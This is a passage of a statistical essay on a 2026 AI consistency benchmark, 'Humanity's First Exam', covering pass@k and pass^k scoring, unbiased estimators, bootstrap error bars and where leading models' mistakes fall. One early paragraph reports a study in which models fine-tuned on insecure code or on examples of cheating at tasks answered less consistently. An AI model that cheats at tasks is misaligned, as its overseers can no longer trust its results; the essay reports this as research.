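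Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 barely moved in either test. Claude Opus 5 was less steady. Its indifference point had a standard deviation of 0.3 tokens between repeats, and it shifted by 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. These results are encouraging for the newest models, but the rewording figures exclude the fifth of versions that differed most, whereas in Humanity's First Exam one bad variant is enough to fail the whole family. A gamble also has no correct answer, so a model can be stable and still choose badly.

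*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) has a neat way to divide a model's variation into the two kinds. It took 20 factual questions and asked each in three versions, one neutral and two with an irrelevant cue, 20 times per version. A judge model then sorted the 60 answers to each question into groups that took the same position. If *G* is the group an answer falls into and *V* is the version of the question, then

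H(*G*) = I(*G*; *V*) + H(*G* | *V*).

H(*G*) is the total spread of the answers, which is zero if they all agree. I(*G*; *V*) is the part that comes from the version, and H(*G* | *V*) is the part that remains when the version stays the same. With answers grouped as right or wrong, models A and B in the invented example have the same total spread, 0.56 nats (a unit of information). All of A's spread is in H(*G* | *V*), and all of B's is in I(*G*; *V*).

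Leading models averaged less than 0.08 nats in that experiment, slightly less than the spread if one answer in 60 differed from the rest. Two models given extra training, one on insecure code and the other on examples of cheating at tasks, averaged 0.54 and 0.64. So an irrelevant cue seldom changes a leading model's answer to a factual question. Still, a model that got one answer in 60 wrong, with errors independent of each other, would fail about a quarter of the exam's families. Swapping the objects in a picture is also a bigger change than adding a cue.

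### Earlier tests with variants

Kelly and colleagues cite two similar math projects from 2024. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned grade-school math problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Srivastava and colleagues wrote programs that generate fresh versions of harder math problems. Both groups wanted to know whether models were solving the problems or remembering them.

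In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of problems while keeping their answers the same. One language model rewrote 1,500 benchmark problems and another removed versions whose answer had changed, leaving about 20 versions per problem. Eight fairly small open models answered each version once at temperature 0. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the grade-school problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all the models and problems, breaking a question into a series of smaller ones made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, and even adding blank space made 11.7% wrong.

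The 38.2% partly reflects the number of versions, because a score that requires every version to be right can only fall as versions are added. The exam's three variants are a much easier test and will miss some weaknesses. In the same experiment, one rewording revealed 30% of the problems on which some rewording changed the result, and five revealed 74%. Three would presumably reveal a share between those two, though the exam's variants may behave differently.

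Bigger models have the problem too. *FormInv* (2026) tested models on several versions of each of 50 theorems. The models were right on 90% to 96% of the items but consistent across versions on only 66% to 82% of the theorems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was on the First Exam's calibration panel, and GPT-4o were one point apart in accuracy and eight points apart in consistency. Eight points is only four of the 50 theorems, so I wouldn't rank models on that difference.

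Variants of a question may change models' scores more than their rankings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Lunardi and colleagues in which paraphrasing lowered benchmark scores significantly but left the rankings largely unchanged.

Memorization is one possible reason for the lower scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) looked for it in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that has been online for years. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways, and six models answered all the versions. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points with plain paraphrases and by 7.0 points when the question described its subject indirectly instead of naming it.

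The 7.0-point drop is a rough figure. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in running the model or reading its answers. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the original questions.

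### When a variant is harder than its seed

Indirect descriptions also make a question harder. If "George Washington" becomes "the general on the one-dollar bill", a model has to identify him before it can answer the original question. A wrong answer might then mean that the model had memorized the original, or only that it failed at the extra step.

The exam has the same problem whenever a variant is slightly harder than its seed. Suppose a model counts four mugs correctly 99.9% of the time, but seven partly hidden mugs only 90% of the time. If the seven mugs were one of the variants, the model would get that variant right in all four trials just 66% of the time, and when the family failed, this variant would usually be the reason. The model would be worse at a harder task, as people are, but not inconsistent in any interesting sense. A researcher would therefore be wrong to blame the failure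 on the new layout, though it would still be a reasonable concern for a shopkeeper who wants software to count stock.

Thakur and colleagues ranked 32 kinds of rewording by how many correct answers each one turned wrong, and the rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.77. They conclude that fragility depends on the rewording, not the model. But the rankings would also be similar if some rewordings simply made the problems harder.

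Humanity's First Exam tries to rule that out by comparing rewordings of different lengths. Rewordings that kept a problem about the same length turned 19.6% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 28.9% for those that shortened it and 34.7% for those that more than doubled its length. This is weak evidence, because a shorter problem isn't necessarily easier and may have lost a helpful detail.

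One rewording in the paper's opening example may be missing the numbers needed to answer it. The task is to add up the thickness of four books, and the answer is 188 mm. Phi-4 failed a version written as a string of questions, saying it didn't have enough information. The paper prints only part of that version, and that part contains no measurements. Only a model checked the rewordings, and if the rest of this one has no measurements either, that model missed the problem and Phi-4 was right.

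People did validate the variants in *GSM-SEM* (2026), which change the facts of a math problem but keep its calculations and answer. The variants are meant to be about as hard as the originals, yet fourteen models did worse on them. This is better evidence that models depend on familiar versions of a problem, although the variants may still be harder.

The most useful check for Humanity's First Exam would be to have people answer the variants as well as the seeds. For models, the variants could be easier or harder than the seeds. Every seed is in the exam because a panel model failed it at least once. If the variants didn't go through the same filter, they are probably easier for models on average, even if a few are harder. Separate scores for seeds and variants would quickly show whether they are.

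### What the families cover

Of the 136 families, 79 use images and 57 are text only, so a model that can't process images would score at most 42%. For someone who only uses a chatbot for writing, the score on the text families alone is more useful.

Each family is worth about 0.7 percentage points of the total score, so a category's influence depends on how many families it has. Constraint satisfaction has 13 families and makes up nearly 10% of the score, while causal and counterfactual reasoning has two and makes up 1.5%.

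The weighting can change which model looks better. Suppose one model fails only the two causal families, and another fails only four of the 13 constraint families. The first scores 98.5% and the second 97.1%. If each of the 20 categories counted equally, the first would score 95.0% and the second 98.5%. Neither weighting is clearly right. Weighting the categories equally would let two families decide a twentieth of the score, which is a lot to base on two pictures or paragraphs. It's probably best not to quote scores for the smallest categories at all, since on causal reasoning, for example, a model can only get 0%, 50% or 100%.

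### Public and private questions

Google DeepMind chose the 112 public prompts to represent the different parts of the exam, and keeps the rest private so that AI companies can't train on the answers. This worry is well founded. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, and for 13.8% of them the results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer. They also hid one wrong option in each question and asked models to supply it. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question. The paper's headline figure of 72.5% is less convincing because it also counts questions in which a model filled in a single missing word, and language models are very good at guessing words from context.

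Rojas adds that models can't look anything up during the exam, because the test environment has no internet access, and that the main score combines public and private prompts. Combining them limits how much a company could gain by training on the public ones. If DeepMind released whole families, 28 of the 136 families are public. A model that would otherwise score 80% on those 28 would gain about four points overall by learning them perfectly, which could still decide a close contest.

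By contrast, Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, scores models on the public questions and reports no results for the private ones. Publishing separate public and private scores for the First Exam would help reveal only blatant cheating. With 28 public families, luck could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 17 points for a model that scored around 80%.

The secrecy is also incomplete. Companies usually run their best models on their own servers, so testing a model means sending its company the private questions. The answers aren't sent, but almost anyone can answer these questions. Google also holds the whole answer key to an exam in which its own models compete, and outsiders have to trust it to keep the key from the people who train those models.

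The main drawback is that outsiders can't check most of the questions. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, estimated that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated the finding and later launched a version that it updates regularly. FutureHouse could check the answers because the questions were public. Anyone can check whether the First Exam's published variants are as easy as their seeds, but outsiders can't do the same for the private ones. DeepMind could let independent reviewers see the private families under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the families once models stop failing them.

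## How the trials are run and turned into scores

Faisal reports that DeepMind gave each model every prompt six times. That makes 3,264 answers per model and 58,752 in total. The 18 models include the companies' strongest models and "fast-tier" ones built for speed and low cost. Each trial was a single question and reply, with no web search, code or system prompt.

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company puts before the user's message. Consumer chatbots usually have a long one, and some also let the model run code on a picture, for instance to enlarge part of it. Someone who tries the neon sign question in a chatbot app is therefore not quite repeating the exam, and may get better or worse answers than they would expect from the scores.

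Many current models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Rojas mentions "specific reasoning settings" without naming them, and warns that scores shift with how much computing a model uses for each answer. A score therefore applies only to a model at a particular setting, and a company that runs the same model at a cheaper setting may not get the same result.

### Marking the answers

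Neither Faisal nor Rojas describes the grader, though the choice of grader could affect how even simple answers are marked. On the neon sign question, for example, a model could reply "green, yellow, white, blue, blue", with every color right but commas in place of the required semicolons. Software that compares text character by character would reject that answer, while a person or a language model acting as the grader might accept it. Rejecting it is fair because the question asks for semicolons, but rejecting "four" because the key has "4" would not be.

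Any grader has to be extremely accurate, because a family passes only if all 16 answers are correct and the grader marks every one of them correct. If a grader wrongly rejected one correct answer in a hundred at random, a model that never made a mistake would score 0.99^16, or about 85%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% limits how common random marking errors can be. Even if Astra never made a mistake, they could have affected only about one answer in 200, since the chance of 16 answers all being marked correctly would then be 0.995^16, or 92.3%. Astra was marked wrong on 2.2% of single trials, more than four times that rate, so most of its recorded errors must have another cause. The grader could still be consistently rejecting one particular way of writing an answer, which would affect scores in the same way as a wrong answer key.

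A trial can also fail for reasons unrelated to the question, such as a server timeout. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out business tasks, counts such failures as wrong. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also keeps failed and incomplete trials in its totals. That makes sense for an agent that has to finish a job, but it would fit Humanity's First Exam badly, because Kelly and colleagues exclude the stability of the service from their definition of reliability. The policy consistent with that definition would be to run the trial again.

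### Three ways to score repeated trials

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of answering a prompt correctly in every trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. Researchers use three scores:

- pass@1 = *p*, the chance that a single trial is correct.
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* trials is correct. All *k* trials are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass@k covers every other case.
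- pass^k = *p*^*k*, the chance that all *k* trials are correct.

With one trial the three are equal. With four they are far apart.

| Chance *p* of a correct answer | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% |

As a model's success rate per trial rises from 80% to 99%, pass@4 hardly changes, while pass^4 more than doubles. A benchmark that reports only pass@4 therefore can't distinguish a model that fails one time in five from one that fails one time in a hundred.

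The standard form of pass@k comes from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex. Programmers can check code with unit tests, small programs that run it and compare the result with the expected one. If a model writes ten versions of a function and one passes the tests, the programmer keeps that one and discards the rest. For that kind of work, the right measure is whether at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

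Yao and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", for customer service. In the benchmark, an agent helps simulated customers of a shop and an airline while following the company's rules. Consistency matters in this setting because an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten still gets one customer's booking wrong. A language model also plays the customer, so the wording varies between trials of the same request, whereas Humanity's First Exam uses an identical prompt in all six trials.

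A model's pass^k score has to be calculated for each prompt first and then averaged. The caret is part of the name, not an instruction to raise the model's average accuracy to a power, although Rojas invites that mistake by calling the exam's main measure "family pass to the fourth power". For example, two hypothetical models could both average 97.8% on single trials but have different pass^4 scores. If the first has a 97.8% chance of being right on every prompt, its pass^4 is 0.978^4, or 91.5%. If the second is always right on 97.8% of the prompts and always wrong on the rest, its pass^4 is 97.8%.

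### How six trials give a score for four

Estimating pass^4 from six trials by raising the share of correct answers to the fourth power gives too high a figure on average. With five correct out of six, this shortcut gives (5/6)^4, or 48%. A model with a 95% chance of answering a prompt correctly would get four in a row right 81.5% of the time, but if DeepMind repeated the six-trial test many times, the shortcut would average 85.3%. The model is sometimes lucky and sometimes unlucky in its six trials, and the fourth power magnifies good luck more than bad. Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of shortcut for pass@k consistently gives too low a figure.

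*τ-bench* avoids the problem by counting combinations. If *c* of *n* trials were correct, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are 15 ways to choose four trials from six. If one of the six was wrong, an all-correct set of four must come from the other five, and there are five ways to choose it. The estimate is therefore 5/15, or one third. The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), which subtracts the share of sets that contain only wrong answers.

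| Correct trials out of six | Average accuracy | Estimate of pass^4 | Estimate of pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 67% | 1/15 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 0 | 14/15 |
| 1 | 17% | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. The probability that all four trials in any given set are correct is *p*^4, so the average over the 15 sets also has an expected value of *p*^4.

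Low estimates, such as one third for a model that was right five times out of six, offset others that are much too high. For example, a model whose true chance of answering correctly is five in six will get all six right about a third of the time, and its estimate will then be 1.

The choice of formula matters less as the number of trials grows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives both formulas and runs 20 trials per task. If 19 of the 20 are correct, the chance of four correct trials in a row is 80% by the combination formula and 81.5% by the shortcut.

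*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the pass@k formula depends on two assumptions, which also apply to pass^k. First, the trials must be independent draws from the model. Fresh attempts at the same prompt should be, unless a provider reuses a stored answer or changes the model version partway through. Second, the number of trials should be reasonably large relative to *k*. Here there are only six trials and *k* is 4, so the estimate is still unbiased but very noisy for a single prompt, where one wrong answer lowers it from 100% to 33%.

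Even so, the two extra trials help. With only four trials, each prompt would score either 0 or 1. For a prompt with a 95% chance per trial, running six trials instead of four reduces the standard deviation of the estimate (its typical distance from the true value) from 0.39 to 0.31.

Kelly and colleagues say their scores build on Yao and colleagues' work, and the published results suggest that they use this formula or something close to it. If each family either passed or failed, every score would be a whole number of families out of 136. The nearest such scores to Astra's 92.4% are 91.9% and 92.6%. Faisal's other figures don't match whole numbers either: Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% is 109.5 families, Claude Fable 5.2's 73.7% is 100.2, and the weakest model's 18.6% is 25.3. So the exam must give some families partial credit. For example, 125 perfect families and two that each earned a third of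 the credit would give Astra's score, as would many other combinations.

### Scoring a family

Family pass^4, the exam's main score, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly in each of four trials, averaged over the 136 families. Each prompt gets six trials, so each family has 24 answers. The natural way to score them is to estimate pass^4 for each prompt and multiply the four results.

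Suppose a model answers three of the four mug questions correctly in all six trials and the fourth in five of six. It has 23 of 24 answers right, an average accuracy of 95.8%. Its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

| Correct trials out of six, by prompt | Average accuracy | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8% | 33.3% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 91.7% | 11.1% |
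| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 91.7% | 6.7% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83.3% | 1.2% |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75.0% | 0% |

Multiplying assumes only that luck on one prompt doesn't carry over to the next. The four prompts share the same logic, so they can all be hard for the same reason, but the product will still be right on average.

The first mistake in a family removes two thirds of that family's credit, or about 0.49 percentage points of the model's total. The same mistake lowers average accuracy by 0.03 points, a sixteenth as much. Later mistakes in the same family remove far less because little credit is left, and a model that has already failed one prompt completely loses nothing more by getting the other three wrong.

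Press descriptions that mention 16 correct answers simplify this procedure. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news summary, goes further and repeats a claim from the technology site The Decoder that even Astra can't answer correctly 16 times in a row. Astra's 92.4% score means that it usually can, though no model did so for every family.

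### The lenient score and the gap

The Family Reliability Gap is the lenient score, family pass@4, minus the strict score, family pass^4, in percentage points. Astra has the smallest gap of the 18 models, at 7.6 points (100 − 92.4), and the largest gap is 80.1 points.

Faisal describes the lenient score as "solving a family at least once", which could mean that a model needs just one correct answer anywhere in the family, or at least one for each of the four prompts. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on every prompt in a family would pass the first rule 97% of the time and the second 12% of the time.

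The two invented models from the mug example both fail the strict score, but the choice of rule affects only one of them. Model A, which made occasional mistakes on every version, passes the lenient score under either rule. It correctly adds to the gap, because it can do the task but doesn't always do it. Model B, which was wrong every time about soup bowls and never about anything else, passes only if one correct answer anywhere is enough. It then adds to the gap as if it were unreliable, although it has shown no sign that it can count soup bowls. If each prompt needs a correct answer, B fails both scores and adds nothing to the gap.

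Kelly and colleagues want to use the gap to test whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. Only the rule that requires a correct answer for each prompt would properly separate those two explanations.

The published scores fit the looser rule better. The weakest model lost the equivalent of about 111 families on the strict score. It was also one of 12 models for which Kelly and colleagues report lenient scores of at least 98.5%, so it lost no more than about two families on that measure. If every prompt needed a correct answer, there could be at most a handful of the 544 prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. That could happen if almost all its errors were random slips, but there would normally be at least a few dozen questions a weak model can't answer, especially in an exam with so many pictures. If one correct answer anywhere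 is enough, even a weak model should have a lenient score near 100%.

If the exam uses the looser rule, the top five models' 100% lenient scores are also poor evidence that the answer keys are correct. A model could get full marks on a family with three wrong keys, as long as the fourth was right.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, suggests that a pass^k far below pass@k means success depends heavily on chance. This is reasonable when both scores come from repeats of one task. For a family score, it is true of Model A but not of Model B. Kelly and colleagues also use pass@4 and pass^4 for single prompts, and the difference between them measures chance more cleanly because the prompt stays the same.

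The gap between the lenient and strict scores also adds little to the ranking. Rojas reports that the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% on the lenient measure, so ranking them from smallest gap to largest gives mostly the same order as ranking them from highest strict score to lowest.

### Error bars

A different set of 136 families, written by the same people in the same way, would have given somewhat different scores. Kelly and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals to indicate how different. According to Rojas, the intervals come from a bootstrap, which uses the existing data to imitate a new sample. A computer draws 136 families at random from the exam's 136, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families turn up more than once and others not at all. It calculates the model's score on that set, then repeats the process 10,000 times. In the usual version,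 the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 10,000 scores.

The computer draws whole families, with all their prompts and trials, because errors tend to cluster within families. Astra, for example, got 2.2% of its answers wrong, or about 72 answers, and lost the equivalent of 10.3 families on the strict score. If the exam multiplies the four estimates, any family with a mistake loses at least two thirds of its credit, so the wrong answers must have fallen in at most 15 families. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 56 families.

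Treating Astra's 3,264 answers as independent would therefore exaggerate how much is known about it. The standard error of its average accuracy, meaning the typical size of the sampling error, would appear to be less than 0.3 points. If the 72 wrong answers were spread evenly over 13 families, the true figure would be about 0.6. Drawing prompts one at a time also wouldn't work for family pass^4, because four prompts from four different families don't make a family.

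The standard error of a strict score *s* on 136 families is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/136). The true value is slightly smaller because of partial credit.

| Model | Family pass^4 | Rough standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 2.3 points | 88% to 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 3.4 points | 74% to 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 3.8 points | 66% to 81% |

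Astra leads Carbon by nearly 12 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Carbon leads Fable by seven points, but their intervals overlap a good deal.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two models differ, though, because all the models answered the same families. A draw of families that is hard for one model is probably hard for the other too, so much of its effect cancels out when their scores are compared. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* accounts for this by comparing two methods on the same 10,000 random sets of tasks and recording the difference each time. Doing the same for each pair of models would give better evidence about the First Exam's ranking than separate error bars do.

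Even a paired comparison can't distinguish models whose scores are very close. Ignoring partial credit, if the better model passes every family the other one passes plus five more, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. With six more, it would be about 3%, which meets the usual 5% standard. So two models must differ by at least six families, or 4.4 points, for the test to distinguish them, and by more if each passes some families that the other fails. The top five averaged 85.8%, with Astra at the top and Carbon at the bottom, and the three models between them averaged 85.4%. Unless those three are unusually spread out, the test probably can't distinguish some of the models ranked second to fifth.

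The bootstrap also can't measure the uncertainty in a lenient score of 100%. Every random set of that model's families scores 100% too, so the interval has no width. The model might still fail other families of this kind. A model that fails one family in fifty on average would solve 136 families in a row about 6% of the time.

Running more trials would probably narrow the strict score's error bars only a little. Extra trials reduce the random variation within each prompt, but Astra lost its points on a small number of families, and how many such families ended up in the exam is partly chance. Only adding families would reduce that source of error, and halving the standard error would take four times as many, or 544 families and 2,176 prompts.

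## What the first results show about consistency

The best models answer nearly every question on Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try, but none of the 18 is right every time. Kelly and colleagues report that the top five have an average accuracy of 96% to 98% and a perfect lenient score, yet average only 85.8% on the strict score, family pass^4. (Rojas gives 85.6%, and Techkoll repeats it.)

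| Model | Average accuracy | Strict score | Families lost, out of 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 85% to 92% (inferred) | 10 to 20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 82% to 88% (inferred) | 17 to 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 96% | 80.5% | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.7% | 36 |
| Weakest of the 18 | – | 18.6% | 111 |

The ranges for Sol and Neon follow from the 85.4% average of the three models between Astra and Carbon. Sol ranks second overall, so it must be at least 85.4%, and Neon, in third place, must be between about 82% and 88%. On 28 November, Faisal found the Kaggle leaderboard unchanged since the launch, and Rojas reported the same top three on 4 December.

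Small differences in accuracy go with large differences in the strict score. Astra beat Neon by one point on single trials, or about 33 answers out of 3,264, but its lead on the strict score was somewhere between five and ten points.

Carbon is Google's flagship, but it came fifth, behind Neon. The site that published Faisal's report also reported that Carbon had solved a 69-year-old geometry problem, the Hadwiger conjecture in three dimensions, yet the model lost about a fifth of the families in an exam about mugs and neon signs. Carbon trailed Neon by between one and seven points, though, and a gap in the lower half of that range could easily be luck.

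The weakest model's score of 18.6% is about what a model would get if it had an independent 90% chance of answering each prompt correctly (0.9^16, or 18.5%). That model's lenient score would be practically 100%, so its Family Reliability Gap would be more than 81 points. The largest gap that Kelly and colleagues found was 80.1 points, so a model that gets nine out of ten easy questions right could have a gap of that size. If the weakest model's mistakes cluster in certain families, as Astra's do, its accuracy would have to be below 90%.

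### Where the mistakes fall

The leading models' mistakes are spread very unevenly across prompts. If Astra's 2.2% error rate had been the same for every prompt, its strict score would have been about 70% instead of 92.4%. The same calculation gives 65% for Sol and 59% for Neon, but both scored at least 20 points higher.

If the exam multiplies the four prompts' estimates, as it appears to, Astra's 72 or so wrong answers fell in 11 to 14 families, and Astra gave 24 correct answers out of 24 in each of the other 122 to 125. Astra lost the equivalent of 10.3 families' full credit, and no family can lose more than its full credit, so at least 11 must have contained a mistake. Multiplying the estimates limits the number to 15, but if there were 15, nearly all of them would have to contain a single mistake each, and the total would be fewer than 40 wrong answers.

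In the families where Astra made mistakes, it got an average of five to seven out of 24 answers wrong. It was right about three quarters of the time, so a person who tried one of those questions once would probably have seen a correct answer.

Clustering helps a user who asks only one kind of question. If Astra handles that family of questions perfectly, it will probably keep doing so, and a few dozen test runs would usually show whether it does. Clustering doesn't help with a job made up of many unrelated questions. If 16 prompts each come from a different family chosen at random, the chance that Astra answers all of them correctly is back to about 70%, because each family could be one of the bad ones.

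Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks, because small error rates compound. This is true if the steps are unrelated, one mistake ruins the whole task, and the task has enough steps. At 96% accuracy, it takes 17 steps for failure to become more likely than success, and at 98% it takes 35. For such a task, a model's average accuracy is a better guide than its strict score. Astra's strict score of 92.4% would make it look much safer than it is.

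### Occasional slips or steady failures

A model that is right three quarters of the time within a family may get one of the four versions wrong every time and the other three right every time, like the invented model that could count steamless mugs but not soup bowls, or it may get every version wrong one time in four. The four hypothetical models below all have Astra's average accuracy, 97.8%. The two lenient-score columns cover both possible rules, which require one correct answer either anywhere in the family or for each prompt.

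| Where the model goes wrong | Strict score | Lenient score, one correct answer per family | Lenient score, one correct answer per prompt | Single prompts: pass@4 minus pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, 2.2% of the time | 70% | 100% | 100% | 8.5 points |
| All four prompts in 12 families, a quarter of the time | 91.3% | 100% | 99.9% | 6.0 points |
| One prompt in each of 12 families, every time | 91.2% | 100% | 91.2% | 0 |
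| All four prompts in three families, every time | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0 |

The model that slips a quarter of the time in 12 families and the model that always fails 12 particular prompts have nearly the same accuracy and strict score, and both come close to Astra's results. The lenient score separates them only if the exam requires a correct answer to every prompt. In that case, the top five's 100% would mean that all their mistakes are slips rather than steady failures. Under the looser rule, which fits the published scores better, a model could score 100% with either kind of mistake.

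Under both rules, the perfect lenient scores rule out the pattern in the last row. For every question, each top-five model answered at least one version correctly at least once.

Astra's strict score shows some real inconsistency. The score is equivalent to 125.7 families, and a family with any mistake can earn at most a third of its credit, so at least two families must have earned partial credit. A family earns partial credit only if the model answers all four prompts correctly in at least four of the six trials, so Astra could clearly answer every version in those families but still made mistakes. However, those families might account for as few as two of its 72 mistakes, and the rest could be of either kind.

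The scores for single prompts, shown in the last column, would largely settle the matter, but Faisal and Rojas report only the family versions.

What a user can do about a model's mistakes depends on how consistent they are. If a model answers a question correctly 75% of the time, asking it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 84%. If it always gets the question wrong, asking again only wastes money, and the user has to avoid that kind of question or find another model.

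### Most mistakes involve pictures

Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as failures of visual perception. According to Rojas, misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. That leaves 19% for other visual mistakes, which presumably include misidentified colors, and 27% for non-visual mistakes.

This is partly because 58% of the prompts include pictures, so those prompts would account for 58% of the mistakes even if models handled pictures and text equally well. After adjusting for that, a prompt with a picture would still be about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one without, if all the non-visual mistakes happened on text-only prompts. The true ratio is probably higher, because some non-visual mistakes must have happened on picture prompts too, such as when a model saw every color correctly but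 left out the semicolons. The difference might be smaller, though, among easy questions chosen without regard to whether a model had failed them.

The 73% may also reflect weak models more than strong ones. If it pools the wrong answers of all 18 models, those that made the most mistakes count the most. The weakest model's score means it gave more than 200 wrong answers, about three times as many as Astra. Astra's mistakes could divide quite differently between pictures and text.

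The cause of a wrong answer is also hard to identify from the answer alone. A model that counts five steamless mugs instead of four may have missed some steam, counted one mug twice, or included a mug from the back row. Only the first is clearly a visual mistake. The second is more like losing track while counting, and the third could come from interpreting "forefront" broadly. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish these causes, but it isn't always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. The total number of visual mistakes is therefore probably more reliable than the breakdown by type.

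The models also make mistakes on text questions. If the families that Astra lost split between pictures and text in the same proportion as the wrong answers, its strict score would be about 90% on the picture families and 95% on the text families. For Fable, the same rough calculation gives 67% and 83%. Someone who only asks a chatbot text questions can expect better results than the overall scores suggest, but Fable would still lose about one in six families of easy text questions.

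### Why longer reasoning helps less with pictures

Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer before they answer helps far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. The press accounts give no figures for either gain. Techkoll, relaying The Decoder, makes the slightly stronger claim that more computing time doesn't solve the problem. That's compatible with the paper, but longer reasoning still helps somewhat with visual perception.

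A likely explanation for the difference is that reasoning works on what a model has already taken in. A lack of room for improvement can't explain it, because the picture questions have more mistakes left to fix.

When a question is in text, the model receives all of its content. A model that has to write a sentence without the letter "e" can draft one, spell it out letter by letter, find an "e" and replace the word. The instruction and the draft both remain available exactly as written, so the model can check the draft against the instruction repeatedly, and more reasoning gives it more chances to catch a mistake.

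A picture usually goes through an extra stage. A component called a vision encoder converts it into lists of numbers, and the language model works from those. If the numbers don't capture a faint wisp of steam above the third mug, then the model can reason for an hour without finding out that it was there. Information theory states this limit precisely. Let *X* be some detail of the picture, *R* the encoder's output and *A* the model's answer. If the model's only access to the picture is through *R*, then

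I(*X*; *A*) ≤ I(*X*; *R*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In words, the answer can't reveal more about the steam than the encoder's output does, however much computation comes in between. Without tools, the model can't enlarge part of the picture and look again either.

The limit applies only to details that the encoder loses. Sometimes the encoder preserves the steam but the model overlooks it, perhaps because it estimates the count without checking each mug. Going through the mugs one at a time could fix the mistake, which may be why extra reasoning helps with pictures at all. Researchers could measure how often each problem occurs by replacing some pictures with written descriptions that list every object, its position and its color, without giving away the answer. If a model fails with the picture but succeeds with the description, the mistake probably came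 from its perception rather than its reasoning.

If most visual mistakes come from the encoder, we would expect a model to fail particular pictures repeatedly while passing their close variants. An encoder normally turns the same picture into the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences, and chance enters only when the model starts drawing tokens. A detail lost in the first trial is therefore lost in all six. A different arrangement of the same mugs produces different numbers, which may represent the steam clearly. Borderline cases complicate this, because a model that gives the two answers similar probabilities may answer 4 in some trials and 5 in others. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 on the picture prompts alone would show whether steady failures or occasional slips are more common.

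Visual mistakes may make up such a large share of the total partly because reasoning does little to reduce them. In an invented example, models with little time to reason make 100 mistakes, half of them visual. If extra reasoning removes two thirds of the non-visual mistakes and a tenth of the visual ones, 17 non-visual and 45 visual mistakes remain. The visual share rises from 50% to 73%, even though the models make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

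It also limits how much a company could gain on this exam by raising its model's reasoning setting. If more reasoning removed every non-visual mistake and no visual ones, Astra's strict score would rise from 92.4% to about 94%, and Fable's from 73.7% to about 81%. These estimates again assume that lost families divide between visual and non-visual mistakes in the same proportions as wrong answers.

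## Whether a model should be scored on being right every time

The argument that Kelly and colleagues make for the strict score comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People hand a task over to a model only if they can count on the result.
2. Automated work repeats simple steps, often with nobody checking them.
3. Average accuracy hides whether a model keeps failing in the same places or could fail anywhere.
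4. So a test of easy tasks should reward unbroken success.

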